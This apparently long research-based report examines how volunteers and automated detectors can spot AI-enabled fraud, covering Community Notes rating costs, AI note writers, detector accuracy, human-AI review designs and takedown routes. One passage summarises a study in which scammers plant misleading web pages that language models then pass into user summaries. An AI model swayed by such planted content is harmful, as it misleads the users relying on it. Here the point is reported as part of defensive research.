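Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note would cost $30.50, with $30 going to a month's phone service for ten accounts and 50 cents to the time spent rating. The table uses their formula to show how different rules would change that cost, but it does not account for X's other safeguards.

| Rule | Accounts needed | Cost of one note |
|---|---|---|
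| Any account can rate any note | 10 | $30.50 |
| Accounts must keep a phone number for six months first | 10 | about $180 |
| Each account can rate only a random 1% of notes | 1,000 | about $3,000 |
| Both restrictions | 1,000 | about $18,000 |

Even $3,000 might be worth paying for a fraud that brings in $1,000 an hour. An attacker who used the same ten accounts on 100 notes in a month would pay only about 80 cents per note under the first rule. X's search for accounts that vote together is important because it forces attackers to keep replacing accounts instead of spreading their cost over many notes.

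X requires contributors' accounts to be at least six months old. This slows attackers who haven't planned ahead, but they may be able to buy old accounts. The rule also excludes some honest people, including victims who join a site to get help. A fraud-reporting system could avoid that by accepting reports from anyone and applying the account-age requirement only to people who vote on them.

*Random assignment* makes manipulation hardest and doesn't require anyone to prove who they are. But the datasets that Selvam's and Truong's teams used contain only about 70 ratings per note, less than half the average given earlier. A strict 1% rule would leave less than one rating per note unless the people chosen responded much more often. X avoids the problem by letting everyone rate and using solicited ratings as a check. Scam notes get few ratings of any kind, so for them the check may rest on very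 little data. Random raters may also know nothing about cryptocurrency, while people who choose to rate such notes often know something about it. Small forums have too few members for random assignment to work.

Proof of personhood is a credential showing that its holder is a distinct human being, ideally without revealing which one. A system that accepts only one account per credential would prevent a single operator from running a thousand accounts. But people can rent out their credentials, and a criminal organisation can use those of its staff. The limit would also have made no difference in the British election if the five accounts belonged to five real people. The privacy risk depends on whether anyone can connect the credential to a contributor's ratings. X publishes every rating, so if that connection leaked, it could expose volunteers to the people they had accused or to a repressive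 government. People without the required documents or devices couldn't take part.

A system could require a small deposit with each report and refund it if the report proves correct. This would make flooding expensive, but it would also penalise honest people, who are often wrong. In the company that Lain and colleagues studied, 68% of employees' reports were accurate. With a $1 deposit, those employees would have lost an average of 32 cents per report, about a third of what a spammer would lose on each false report. A criminal can treat the dollar as a business expense, while an unpaid volunteer gets nothing in return for the 32 cents. Someone who has just lost their savings may also be unwilling to send money to another stranger's website.

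## Whether volunteer effort can keep up with machine-generated fraud

Volunteers can fall behind even if nobody attacks them. A fraudster with a chatbot can produce thousands of messages a day, but somebody has to read each suspicious one, and the number of people willing to do this unpaid changes slowly.

### Two rates

Suppose that λ suspicious items arrive each day and volunteers can check μ. While λ is larger than μ, the backlog grows by λ − μ items a day. Delays occur even when λ is smaller than μ, because items arrive in bursts and some take longer to check than others. In the simplest queue model, where arrivals and checking times are random, the average time from arrival to answer is then 1/(μ − λ) days. The table applies this model to a tipline that can check 100 messages a day.

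| Messages arriving each day | Average time to an answer | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.2 hours | 4 messages |
| 95 | 4.8 hours | 19 messages |
| 99 | 24 hours | 99 messages |
| 120 | keeps rising | 600 messages after 30 days, and growing |

Going from 80 messages to 95 quadruples the wait, although the tipline can still answer everybody.

Real backlogs rarely grow indefinitely, because old items stop mattering. For example, a phishing site goes offline, or X locks a note's status after two weeks. When volunteers are overloaded, some items are therefore never judged. If this tipline received 1,000 messages a day, at least 900 would get no answer. Volunteers may also lose interest long before an item expires, as happened with most of the well-rated notes that Laprevotte found stuck for lack of ratings.

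When several people have to judge each item, μ is the number of judgements volunteers make each day divided by the number each item needs. The number needed varies widely. PhishTank's users cast about five votes per verdict in 2007, posts on r/RealOrAI draw about 36 comments each, and Community Notes takes far more judgements per item.

### What a published note costs in volunteer time

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) compares notes by AI note writers with all other notes on X from September 2025 to March 23, 2026. The study comes from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, and argues against regulating content moderation. Contributors wrote 423,915 notes in that time, and 24 active AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them.

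| | AI note writers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Notes published | 5,673 (18.0%) | 35,118 (8.9%) |
| Notes rejected | 718 (2.3%) | 16,130 (4.1%) |
| Ratings received | 1,724,015 | 31,895,441 |
| Ratings per published note | 304 | 908 |
| Rating time per published note | 7.6 hours | 22.7 hours |

The last row uses the study's assumption that a rating takes 1.5 minutes, which nobody has measured. If contributors need only 30 seconds per rating, the times drop to 2.5 and 7.6 hours. The table also leaves out the time people spend writing notes.

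At 1.5 minutes per rating, a million published warnings would take 7.6 million hours if AI wrote them and 22.7 million if people did. That would occupy about 3,800 people working full time for a year in the first case and 11,400 in the second. Contributors were giving about 165,000 ratings a day, or 60 million a year, so a million AI-written warnings would take all of their ratings for five years. Roughly 1.8 million Americans may have lost money in 2025 to what they believed was AI-enabled fraud, so a million warnings would not be excessive.

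But these averages count all the ratings contributors gave, which is more than X needed. The 304 ratings include ratings of notes that failed, and popular notes keep collecting ratings long after they have enough. The invented note about the crypto post reached the threshold with 18 ratings, or 27 minutes of volunteer time. If every note were that good and contributors stopped rating it once it had enough support, a million warnings would take 18 million ratings, less than a third of what X's contributors give in a year.

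The shortage on X is therefore mostly due to how ratings are spread across notes. The average note in Purnell's data had 79 ratings. Yet in June 2026, 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer than ten, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's Community Notes team. X can't simply shift ratings from one note to another, because people mostly rate notes on posts they have come across.

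### Whether AI notes are really three times cheaper

X published AI notes at twice the rate of human notes, which explains most of the difference between 304 and 908 ratings per published note. The rest is because AI notes drew an average of 55 ratings each, compared with 81 for human notes. This gap may have little to do with quality, since notes that arrive late also get fewer ratings. If AI notes had averaged 81 ratings and X had still published 18% of them, each published note would have taken about 450 ratings.

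The "human" group is also mixed because it includes every note that didn't come through X's official channel for AI writers. In 17.6% of these notes, the writer argued that the post was not misleading. X doesn't show such notes to the public, so they use up ratings but can't become warnings. Without them, the human publication rate would be about 10.9%, and the average number of ratings per published note would fall to roughly 750, assuming the excluded notes drew an average number of ratings. Both figures are approximate because contributors can rate these notes helpful, so a few may be among the 35,118 that the study counts as published.

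The group also includes automated scam warnings. Human notes cited Web3 Antivirus's website 1,697 times, more than any other site except X and Wikipedia. Notes with these citations make up at most 0.4% of the group, so they barely affect the comparison. The low count suggests that the account has slowed down a lot since DDIA (2025) counted its 43,000 notes, unless it has changed its links or X has deleted most of the posts it warned about.

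A bigger problem for studying fraud is that the two groups write about different things. Purnell notes that AI writers largely don't write about crypto spam. They can only write about posts that X offers them, and X chooses these from users' requests for a note and from remarks such as asking its chatbot Grok whether a post is true. X therefore doesn't offer them scams that nobody has questioned yet, so the 18% publication rate is a poor guide to how often warnings about new scams would be published.

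#### AI and human notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker (2026) made a fairer comparison in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They ran their own AI note writer on X for three months from November 2025. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on some of the same posts.

Raters modestly preferred the AI notes to the human ones. On X's scale from 0 to 1, politically central raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher, and the gap was smaller among raters with more extreme outlooks. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time, the AI note was rated higher 15.8% of the time, and the human note was rated higher 13.2% of the time.

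Even so, X published only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. On posts that had both kinds, two thirds of the human notes came first, because the AI writer had to wait for users to flag the post. The median human note received 51 ratings, and the median AI note received 22.

Li and Bakker don't calculate how many ratings are used per published note, but their averages imply about 455 for the AI notes and 610 for the human ones. By that measure, human notes use about 1.3 times as many ratings as AI notes, not three times as many. These figures cover only one AI writer, and others may do better, but much of the saving in ratings in Purnell's data probably comes from which posts the AI accounts write about.

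The results by subject are discouraging for deepfake scams, because the AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. It had no reverse image search or other specialised detection tools, which may explain this. Yet AI writers mark 39% of their notes as about manipulated media, while human writers mark 13% of theirs.

Raters were also more likely to call the AI's notes unnecessary, usually because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. R Street found the same fault and counted 277,282 ratings that marked an AI note as not needed. At 1.5 minutes each, those ratings took contributors about 6,900 hours.

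#### What the waiting notes are worth

Purnell also found 7,040 AI notes that were unpublished only because they had too few ratings. He estimates that X would publish 6,193 of them if contributors rated them all, which would more than double the number of published AI notes.

The estimate is almost certainly too high. It assumes that X would publish these notes at the same rate as notes that received a verdict, 89%. But many notes never get a verdict, even with enough ratings. Among human-written notes that had at least ten ratings or a verdict, Miller and colleagues report that X published 10.4% and rejected 9.0%, leaving about 80% undecided. Purnell excluded notes that X's software had blocked because only one side supported them, so the AI notes should be published at a higher rate than 10.4%, but they are unlikely to come close to 88%.

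He proposes sending raters first to notes by writers with good records. X already does some of this by giving its "top writers" priority when it notifies contributors about notes to rate. A writer qualifies if their published notes minus their rejected notes equal at least 4% of all the notes they have submitted. The Web3 Antivirus account, with 3.1% of its notes published, would not qualify. Giving proven writers more priority would probably increase the total number of warnings but leave even fewer ratings for warnings about scams.

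### An AI writer that deletes its weak notes

Miller and colleagues also built the most productive AI note writer, called the Community Writer. It tries to save volunteers' time at each stage:

1. It collects posts from the feeds that X offers to AI writers and predicts which ones could get a published note.
2. Two versions of Grok research the remaining posts and draft notes.
3. Other models discard drafts that look unhelpful, repeat recent mistakes or cite sources that don't match the picture in the post.
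4. After submitting a note, the program checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it seems unlikely to succeed. It usually waits for five ratings but can act after three.

Very few posts end up with a published note. In four weeks of June 2026, the largest feed supplied 682,889 posts. The program kept 17% of them, submitted notes on 8,981, and had notes published on 946.

The Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes that month and 52% of those X published, but its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings. These shares imply that everyone else's notes received 3.8 times as many ratings per published note. The program's designers made this comparison, and it doesn't separate the effect of deleting notes from that of choosing promising posts.

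Both ways of saving time could work against warnings about fraud. A note effectively needs ten ratings, so the program skips posts too obscure to attract them, including scams advertised to a small audience or posted from a new account. Deleting notes early might let a scammer with a few accounts remove a warning before anyone else has rated it. AI writers also have to wait for the public, and half the posts in the largest feed were already more than three hours old when they appeared there.

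AI drafting has nevertheless increased the number of warnings. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of notes X published each day rose by 86%, while total ratings seem to have grown far more slowly. Every note still needs human ratings before it appears, but better drafts and a better choice of posts can produce more warnings from the same number of ratings.

#### When people help to write

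X's collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and contributors help revise, require more work from each volunteer and have reached helpful status much less often than other notes. De and colleagues examined all 19,146 versions up to May 2026 and found a success rate of only 1.8%, compared with 14.1% for ordinary AI notes and 9.0% for human ones. Contributors gave 211,850 ratings and suggestions, or roughly 600 to 1,100 per success, depending on whether one counts versions or posts.

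Only 41% of people who rated the first version of a collaborative note also rated the second, and X treats each version as a new note that needs new ratings. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for an ordinary AI note. About 5% of the suggestions were just objections to the use of AI.

The revisions improved the notes, and 76.5% of the posts had no other kind of note. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version to the next, which would make better use of the few people who take part.

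### How many people do the work

By June 2026, about 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues put the number active in a typical month at 605,000, of whom around 40,000 write notes. At 165,000 ratings a day, the average active contributor gives about eight ratings a month, or 12 minutes of work. In theory, doubling the number of ratings would take each contributor only another 12 minutes a month.

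A small group of volunteers does much of the writing and rating. Since 2024, the top 1% of authors have written 36% of all helpful notes, and the top 7.5% have written half. De and colleagues found that the people who rate collaborative notes had given an average of 936 ratings each, nearly four times as many as those who rate other notes. These raters are already busy, so extra ratings would have to come mostly from people who now rate very little.

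Keeping new authors is getting harder. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. The number of monthly authors fell by 8.4% in 2025, according to Indicator, although it grew among people writing in Japanese.

It is unclear whether publishing more of volunteers' notes would keep them writing. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared first-time authors whose notes had just passed the 0.40 threshold for publication with those whose notes had just missed it. Publication appeared to raise the chance of a second note by 9.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.3 to 23.5, so the true effect could be zero. During a fault in May 2025, when X showed no notes at all, the number of contributors dropped to 57% of its usual level. Those who continued may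 not have noticed the fault, or may not have minded it.

AI accounts now write a large share of the notes. In late 2025, eight of them wrote 5% to 10% of the notes that became visible each day, according to a Columbia Journalism Review article. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% in the first three weeks of May 2026. People were still submitting about as many notes as before, at least until February. AI writers cannot rate notes, so every additional draft is more work for people. People may become less willing to rate if most of what they see comes from software, but the studies so far don't measure this.

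#### Moderators on Reddit

Forum moderators do a different kind of unpaid work because they also have to enforce rules about AI content. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 Reddit moderators whose communities had restricted AI content, partly on principle and partly for practical reasons. The moderators had no reliable detector, so they depended on rules of thumb that were slow and often wrong.

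Some moderators limited the problem by agreeing on clear rules with their members. Rules work on people who want to belong to the forum, but fraudsters have no reason to follow them. The study's 15 interviews show what the work involves, but they are too few to measure how many hours it takes or how the load has changed as AI content has become more common.

### Letting one judgement cover many copies

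Better drafts reduce the number of ratings each warning takes, but the work still grows with the number of frauds. Grouping could prevent that growth. If volunteers judge one example from each group of *g* copies and software applies the verdict to the rest, volunteers face λ/*g* cases a day instead of λ. The tipline that can check 100 messages a day could then handle 50,000 if the average group had more than 500.

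The next table shows how much time a million warnings would take if each group needed 304 ratings, the average for a published AI note, and each rating took 1.5 minutes. The last column adds 1.5 minutes per further copy for one person to confirm that it belongs to the group.

| Copies in each group | Hours if software matches the copies | Hours if a person checks each match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 million | 7.6 million |
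| 10 | 760,000 | 783,000 |
| 100 | 76,000 | 101,000 |
| 1,000 | 7,600 | 33,000 |

X's contributors spend about 1.5 million hours a year on rating. A million warnings would fit within that time if they were handled in groups of ten. In groups of a hundred, they would take about 7% of it, even if a person checked each match.

That check is worth doing because without it, about 270 of every 1,000 software warnings would be wrong at the 27% error rate in the test of reused notes. Grouping also makes a mistaken verdict more harmful, because misjudging one shop could lead to warnings on all its advertisements. But grouping would prevent contradictory verdicts on a single domain, like those on PhishTank.

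Older studies suggest that frauds come in large groups. A single criminal group was behind most of PhishTank's submissions in 2007, and phishing campaigns at the company Lain and colleagues studied averaged 114 emails each. But both studies predate today's chatbots, and the emails in each campaign were similar enough for an ordinary search to find them. No published test seems to have measured how well software groups scams deliberately varied with AI, or how much volunteer time such grouping would save.

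Laprevotte's precedent rule compares notes by their ratings, not their subjects, so it does not group notes about the same scam. A hundred approved warnings about a scam would not reduce the number of ratings needed to approve a warning on the next copy.

Grouping texts by meaning instead of exact wording would catch a scam that a chatbot had reworded. It would also tend to group honest businesses with scams, since a genuine investment firm and a fake one may describe themselves in almost the same words. A shared payment account or web address is much stronger evidence that two offers come from the same people. But a volunteer looking at an advertisement usually sees only the web address, which is easier for a fraudster to change than the account. The account number tends to come later, in a private message to someone who has already agreed to pay.

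## How volunteers and automated detectors can correct each other

Besides finding copies, software can score items as fraudulent or AI-generated without human judgement. Such automated detectors can check every advertisement on a platform, including those no volunteer would come across. They also make mistakes, and volunteers can correct some of these if the items that fool the software don't also fool the volunteers.

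### What detectors examine

Detectors for pictures, video and sound look for traces of the software that made the material. Some look for the regular patterns that image generators leave when they enlarge a small picture. Others have a generator rebuild the picture and measure how closely the copy matches, because generators usually reproduce AI-made images more accurately than photographs.

Text detectors examine wording to estimate whether AI wrote a message or to recognise the pressure and promises typical of scams. Platforms also look at how an account behaves, such as how many strangers it contacts in its first week. Link detectors can check the web address, the age of the domain and the pages the link opens. Banks look for unusual payments, such as a customer's first large transfer to a new account. Some systems combine several kinds of evidence. *ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues,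 2026) describes an earlier program, ScamMagnifier, that goes through a suspicious shop's checkout to examine the merchant and payment services behind it.

A detector can also look for embedded marks of origin. Content Credentials attach a signed record of where a file came from, and SynthID hides a signal in AI-made material. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VendorBench-100* that both depend on voluntary adoption. A fraudster can choose a generator that adds no mark, so a missing mark doesn't show whether AI was used. A mark shows that AI was involved, but not that the item is a fraud.

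### How detectors perform outside the laboratory

Image and video detectors do much worse on new material than on the collections their developers used. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors with 99% accuracy on a standard laboratory collection dropped to 68.2% on real-world deepfakes. Videos on social media often have subtitles, stickers or beauty filters, which cover or alter the traces that detectors rely on.

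von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, tested twelve image detectors, eleven published ones and a variant of their own, on a modern collection of real and AI-made images. With the false-positive rate held at 5%, the best caught 13.5% of the AI images. They also ran the detectors on up to 9,115 ordinary phone photographs. When they used older AI images to set the score at which each detector raises a flag, several flagged no more than 11% of the photographs. When they used modern AI images instead, those same detectors flagged between 17% and 91%. Most of the photographs came from phones made before 2018. Newer phones process pictures more heavily, so they may cause even more false alarms.

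Video is no easier for automated detectors. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors at a 5% false-positive rate. On average they caught between 2.8% and 7.5% of the generated videos, depending on the generator, which is about what flagging 5% of videos at random would catch.

These tests mostly cover free research software. Deshmukh and colleagues also included five commercial services in a test of 79 fake and 21 real images, chosen to be difficult. The best, Neural Defend, caught all but one of the fakes it judged and wrongly flagged three real images. Reality Defender caught 66 fakes and wrongly flagged two real images. The other three services flagged no real images but caught only 25% to 35% of the fakes.

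The test of Neural Defend included only 21 real images, too few to measure its false-positive rate precisely. The rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 36%. If one image in a hundred were fake, about one in four of the images it flagged would be fake at the lower rate, and about one in 37 at the higher.

On the same images, the general-purpose AI models Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini caught 35% and 52% of the fakes, respectively, with at most one false alarm each. Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

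*Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 2,742 samples, many from Reddit's r/Scams forum. The best model chose the right label ("scam", "clean" or "uncertain") about 65% of the time. The models were old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and current ones would probably do better. But human annotators had labelled 29% of the samples "uncertain", which meant that even experts couldn't classify them without details such as the sender's address. A better model couldn't recover those details from the text either.

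### Why two judges help only if their errors differ

Suppose one item in a hundred is a fraud, and a detector flags 90% of frauds and 5% of genuine items. A flag is then 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely on a fraud as on a genuine item. This number is the flag's *likelihood ratio*. The odds of fraud before the flag are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 18 gives 18 to 99, or a 15% chance that a flagged item is a fraud.

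A crowd then judges the flagged item. With r/RealOrAI's recall of 80% and false-positive rate of 33%, its flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.33 = 2.4. If its errors are independent of the detector's, the odds rise to about 44 to 99, a 31% chance of fraud. If the crowd clears the item, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.67 = 0.3, and the chance drops to 5%. (The forum judges whether AI made an item, so its rates are only stand-ins for a crowd that judges fraud.)

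The next table applies these rates to 100,000 items, of which 1,000 are frauds.

| Rule for flagging an item | Frauds flagged | Genuine items flagged | Flags that are right | Items people must judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 0 |
| Crowd alone | 800 | 32,670 | 2% | 100,000 |
| Both must flag it | 720 | 1,634 | 31% | 5,850 |
| Either may flag it | 980 | 35,987 | 3% | 94,150 |

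Requiring flags from both volunteers and the detector removes two thirds of the detector's false alarms but loses a fifth of the frauds it caught. That loss might be acceptable before a platform removes a shop but too large before a bank asks a customer to confirm a payment.

The calculation changes if the detector and the crowd make the same mistakes. A photograph with strange lighting may fool both, and a new shop with no reviews looks suspicious to both. In the following table, the crowd still flags 80% of the frauds that the detector flagged, but the share of the detector's false alarms that it also flags varies.

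| Share of the detector's false alarms that the crowd also flags | Chance of fraud when both flag an item |
|---|---|
| 10% | 59% |
| 33% (independent errors) | 31% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 80% | 15% |

In the last row, the crowd flags false alarms as often as frauds, so its agreement adds nothing to the detector's 15%.

Volunteers who study the same pixels as the detector are likely to share some of its errors. Those who find the original photograph or call the company use different evidence, so they have a better chance of catching the detector's mistakes. The best detector for a crowd also depends on the errors that crowd usually makes. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) found that crowd workers judging videos mostly erred by missing fakes, so a detector that flags content more readily would suit them. One that flags less readily would suit r/RealOrAI better, because its main fault is false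 alarms.

### Experiments with people and machines

In an experiment published in 2022, Matthew Groh and colleagues asked people to judge whether a video was a deepfake, then showed them the estimate of a model that had won a deepfake detection contest and let them change their answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used data from this experiment and nine others to test a different arrangement, in which a person and the AI judge separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides.

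In all ten datasets, this arrangement was 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice. On Groh's videos the gain was about 4.6 points, and 42% of judgements needed the second person. Berger and colleagues calculated these results by pairing people who had already judged the items alone, so they didn't test the arrangement live.

The AI's advice did worse because people usually didn't take it. When the AI correctly disagreed with them, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. A second person judging independently agreed with the AI in 71% of such cases.

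Asking an independent second person worked less well when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. The second person supported the first in only 47% of these cases, while people who received advice kept their own answer 80% of the time. People evidently tended to misjudge the same items as the AI, so human and AI errors were not fully independent.

Adding people can also make a good detector worse. If people are right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, all independently, the arrangement is right with probability

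*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*ah*.

The formula's three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where two people outvote a wrong AI, and where the second person corrects a wrong first person. On r/RealOrAI, comments that gave reasons were right 66% of the time. With people that accurate, by this formula, the combination beats the AI alone only when the AI's accuracy, *a*, is below 79%. In one of Berger's datasets, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. The formula gives 69% for the combination, so the AI would have done better alone.

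People are especially reluctant to accept an accusation. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people written accounts of events such as car accidents, some true and some false. Each account came with a verdict and a confidence level from a fictitious AI. An AI that was right 89% of the time had a 90% chance of rating a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true account. For people who had seen that AI's verdicts, the chance was only 76%.

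People's ratings departed furthest from the AI's when it was very confident that someone was lying. Some of this comes from the rating scale, since an extreme score leaves more room to disagree. But people didn't depart further from confident verdicts of "true" than from hesitant ones. They tended to overestimate their own ability to spot lies, and the researchers also suggest that people dislike accusing someone of lying.

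None of the accounts was a scam message, and volunteers on a forum for suspicious items are probably more willing to accuse than the average person. The result is more worrying for someone who gets a warning about an online partner. Tan, See and Kok (2025), in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, tried to make such warnings more persuasive. Their system imitates a scammer and predicts the next message, so users can compare it with what their correspondent writes. The system helped people recognize scams, especially job scams, but those most at risk were often the least receptive to it.

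### Who should judge first

If the detector goes first, it can clear the obvious cases and send the uncertain ones to people. In the example above, this reduces their work from 100,000 items to 5,850. But people never see the frauds the detector clears. If a video detector caught only 5% of fakes, volunteers would never see most of the rest, so a platform also needs to accept reports from the public and have people check a random sample of cleared items. People should judge the uncertain cases before they see the detector's score, or their errors will start to resemble the detector's.

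If people check first, software can search for copies of what they report, as it did with the company emails that Lain and colleagues studied. This works for new scams that no detector would recognise yet, but only after someone reports one.

One common way to find reworded copies is to convert each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists, and then score how similar each pair is, up to a maximum of 1. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) gave a report the same label as one that a person had already checked if the two scored at least 0.7. *PsyScam* (2025) deleted reports as duplicates if they scored above 0.8. Both cut-offs were for sorting research data, and a platform would need a much stricter test before using a match to block a business.

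Software can also search for shared identifiers. In one investigation by Kaur and colleagues, their software looked up a trading website's company registration number and found it on two other trading sites. The official register showed that the number belonged to a retail company with no apparent connection to the first site.

### Software that collects the evidence

ReDence, developed by Kaur and colleagues, documents its evidence so that people can check its final verdict. It uses two small language models, one to plan the investigation, interpret the findings and write a report, and the other to make quick choices such as which link to open. The software can fill in forms with invented details, click through several pages and search the web for the names and phone numbers it finds.

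In one case, an automated detector investigated a website offering a free backpack under the logo of Dick's Sporting Goods, an American retailer. It found that the names of supposed past winners led nowhere and that the countdown restarted when it reached zero. It then completed the survey, "won" the prize and reached a page asking for credit card details. Each entry in its report gives the source of a finding and the action that produced it, so a person can check the conclusion.

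ReDence investigated 3,051 websites that people had already checked, taking a median of 44 seconds per site. It missed 31 of 1,551 scams and wrongly flagged 47 of 1,500 genuine sites, so it was about 31 times as likely to flag a scam as a genuine site. If one site in a hundred were a scam, a flagged site would have a 24% chance of being fraudulent.

Two people with experience in analysing scams also examined 120 of the sites, half of them scams, spending up to two minutes on each. They agreed on the right answer for 37 of the 60 scams and 51 of the 60 genuine sites. For those 37 scams, they noted an average of 2.8 relevant findings per site, compared with seven in ReDence's reports. The reports therefore contained more evidence than the experts found in two minutes, but the experts had to give their verdicts before reading them, so the test did not measure how much the reports would improve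 anyone's judgement.

Analysts at web hosting companies seem to have found the reports useful. Twelve companies commented on 104 of the reported sites, saying that the reports revealed evidence their analysts had missed and made cases quicker to verify. Two companies wanted the most important evidence to come first.

From October 1 to 28, 2026, ReDence investigated 552,809 working websites from a live feed. It flagged 4,054, and the researchers confirmed 4,042 as scams. They also checked 2,000 of the sites it had cleared and found one more scam. That suggests ReDence missed about 270 scams in total, but because the estimate rests on a single case, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from fewer than ten to about 1,500.

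Twelve false alarms is surprisingly few, since at the rate in the earlier test ReDence would have flagged about 17,000 genuine sites. For that test, the researchers had chosen genuine sites that offered products or services like those in the scams, which made them harder to tell apart from scams than most new websites. The people who confirmed the flags also knew that the software had raised them, which may have made them more likely to agree.

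Google Safe Browsing and three similar tools together detected only 27.5% of these scams when ReDence found them. They detected 61% of the sites that stole passwords, but only 17% of the rest, such as fake shops and investment schemes.

#### What volunteers can add to the software's evidence

A victim or local volunteer could correct many of ReDence's mistakes. It missed nine job scams because the demand for money came only after the applicant had moved to WhatsApp or Telegram. It missed seven investment scams because it couldn't register and see the request for a deposit. Five fake government sites showed it harmless pages because of its location. In each case, somebody who had been through the scam could supply a screenshot of the missing step.

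Local knowledge could also prevent false alarms. ReDence wrongly flagged ten small financial firms in India, Germany, Brazil and South Africa because their websites lacked company details. It also flagged 14 new shops with few reviews. A customer who had received an order from one of these shops could help clear it, although a scammer could pose as that customer.

Scammers can also plant evidence for the software to find. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) gave 19 language models web pages containing false or misleading claims and asked whether to include them in a summary for a user. The models included between 62% and 98% of the pages, depending on the model. When they were also given a fact-check and a warning about the source, most included fewer than 7%, though the worst included 32%. Volunteers' archives, such as the replies on Cofacts, could supply some of these fact-checks,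 provided that scammers can't write the replies themselves.

### Training detectors on volunteers' reports

ReDence itself depends on volunteers. Kaur and colleagues found its training examples through 2,175 reports that the public made to the Better Business Bureau's Scam Tracker. Two experts checked the websites and identified 728 scams.

That checking matters because people often mislabel what they submit. Topcuoglu and colleagues paid online workers to send screenshots of legitimate messages, but annotators classified 279 of the 857 submissions as scams and only 376 as clean. Reports can also repeat one another. *PsyScam* found that some victims submitted the same report several times, which would make a detector give too much weight to a single case.

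Random mistakes do limited damage if there is enough data. Suppose that volunteers label a fraud correctly with probability *r* and wrongly label a genuine item as fraud with probability *f*. If an item with certain features has a probability *p* of being a fraud, volunteers will call it one with probability

*f* + (*r* − *f*) × *p*.

With *r* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.33, this is 33% for items that are certainly genuine and 80% for items that are certainly frauds. A detector trained on these labels would score genuine items too high but still rank frauds above them.

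Mistakes that volunteers share are worse than individual ones. If volunteers call 90% of new small shops fraudulent, the detector will learn to rate honest new shops as more suspicious than real frauds. More labels from the same volunteers will only reinforce this error. If the developers also test the detector on volunteers' labels, the error will be scored as correct, so they need a separate test set that experts have checked.

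A fraudster can create such an error on purpose, for example by reporting many invented scams that resemble a competitor's website. Research on malicious Android apps suggests that this may not take many reports. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) changed a detector's verdict on chosen harmless apps by altering 0.015% of its training data, or 15 in every 100,000 examples.

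Even correct labels go out of date. Papasavva, Johnson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 223 studies in *Application of AI-based Models for Online Fraud Detection and Analysis* and concluded that detectors trained on old scams become less effective as scams change, and that a detector built for one type of scam is unlikely to work on others. ReDence did almost as well on five types of scam that were absent from its training data as on the seven that were in it, perhaps because it investigates what a site does instead of just matching its wording. However, its test reports were only a few weeks newer than its training reports, so the test is weak evidence of how well it will work as scams change over time.

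### Where a model may already do better than a crowd

The case for automated detection is clearest for scam websites that anyone can open. ReDence missed 2% of them in its main test, while two experienced people with two minutes per site failed to agree on the right answer for 38%. Nobody has given the same sites to a large group of volunteers with unlimited time. Such a group might do much better than the two people did, but few volunteers could examine half a million websites in a month.

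Desai and colleagues showed that current models also recognise long AI-written texts better than most people do. This could help a journal editor find undisclosed AI writing, but it wouldn't settle whether a paper's data were invented.

There is less evidence for pictures. Neural Defend caught more fakes than r/RealOrAI and had a lower false-positive rate, but it was tested on different images, only 21 of which were real. Most of the other image and video detectors tested were too unreliable to replace people who can trace a picture to its source.

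A model, like a crowd, can check private conversations, such as those in romance scams, only if someone shares the messages. But a model can return a result immediately and in private, which may matter to someone too embarrassed to post the messages on a forum.

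## How a warning leads to removal, blocking or a stopped payment

A correct verdict from volunteers or software can stop a fraud only if somebody who controls the advertisement, the website, the phone number or the money acts on it. These are usually different organisations, and each can cut off only its own part. For example, a fake investment adviser might find targets through an advertisement, send them to a website, call from a rented number and give them an account to pay.

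| Who acts | What they can stop | What they usually want to see |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | A post, advertisement or account | A link to the item and a breach of the platform's rules or the law |
| Domain registrar or web host | A domain, or the pages on it | The full address and evidence of what the site does |
| Browser blocklist | Most visits to a page, by showing a warning first | An address that the list's own checks confirm as deceptive |
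| Telephone company | Calls or texts from a number | The forwarded text, or the number and signs of a pattern |
| Bank | A payment, or the account that receives it | Reasonable grounds for suspicion, usually from a customer or another bank |
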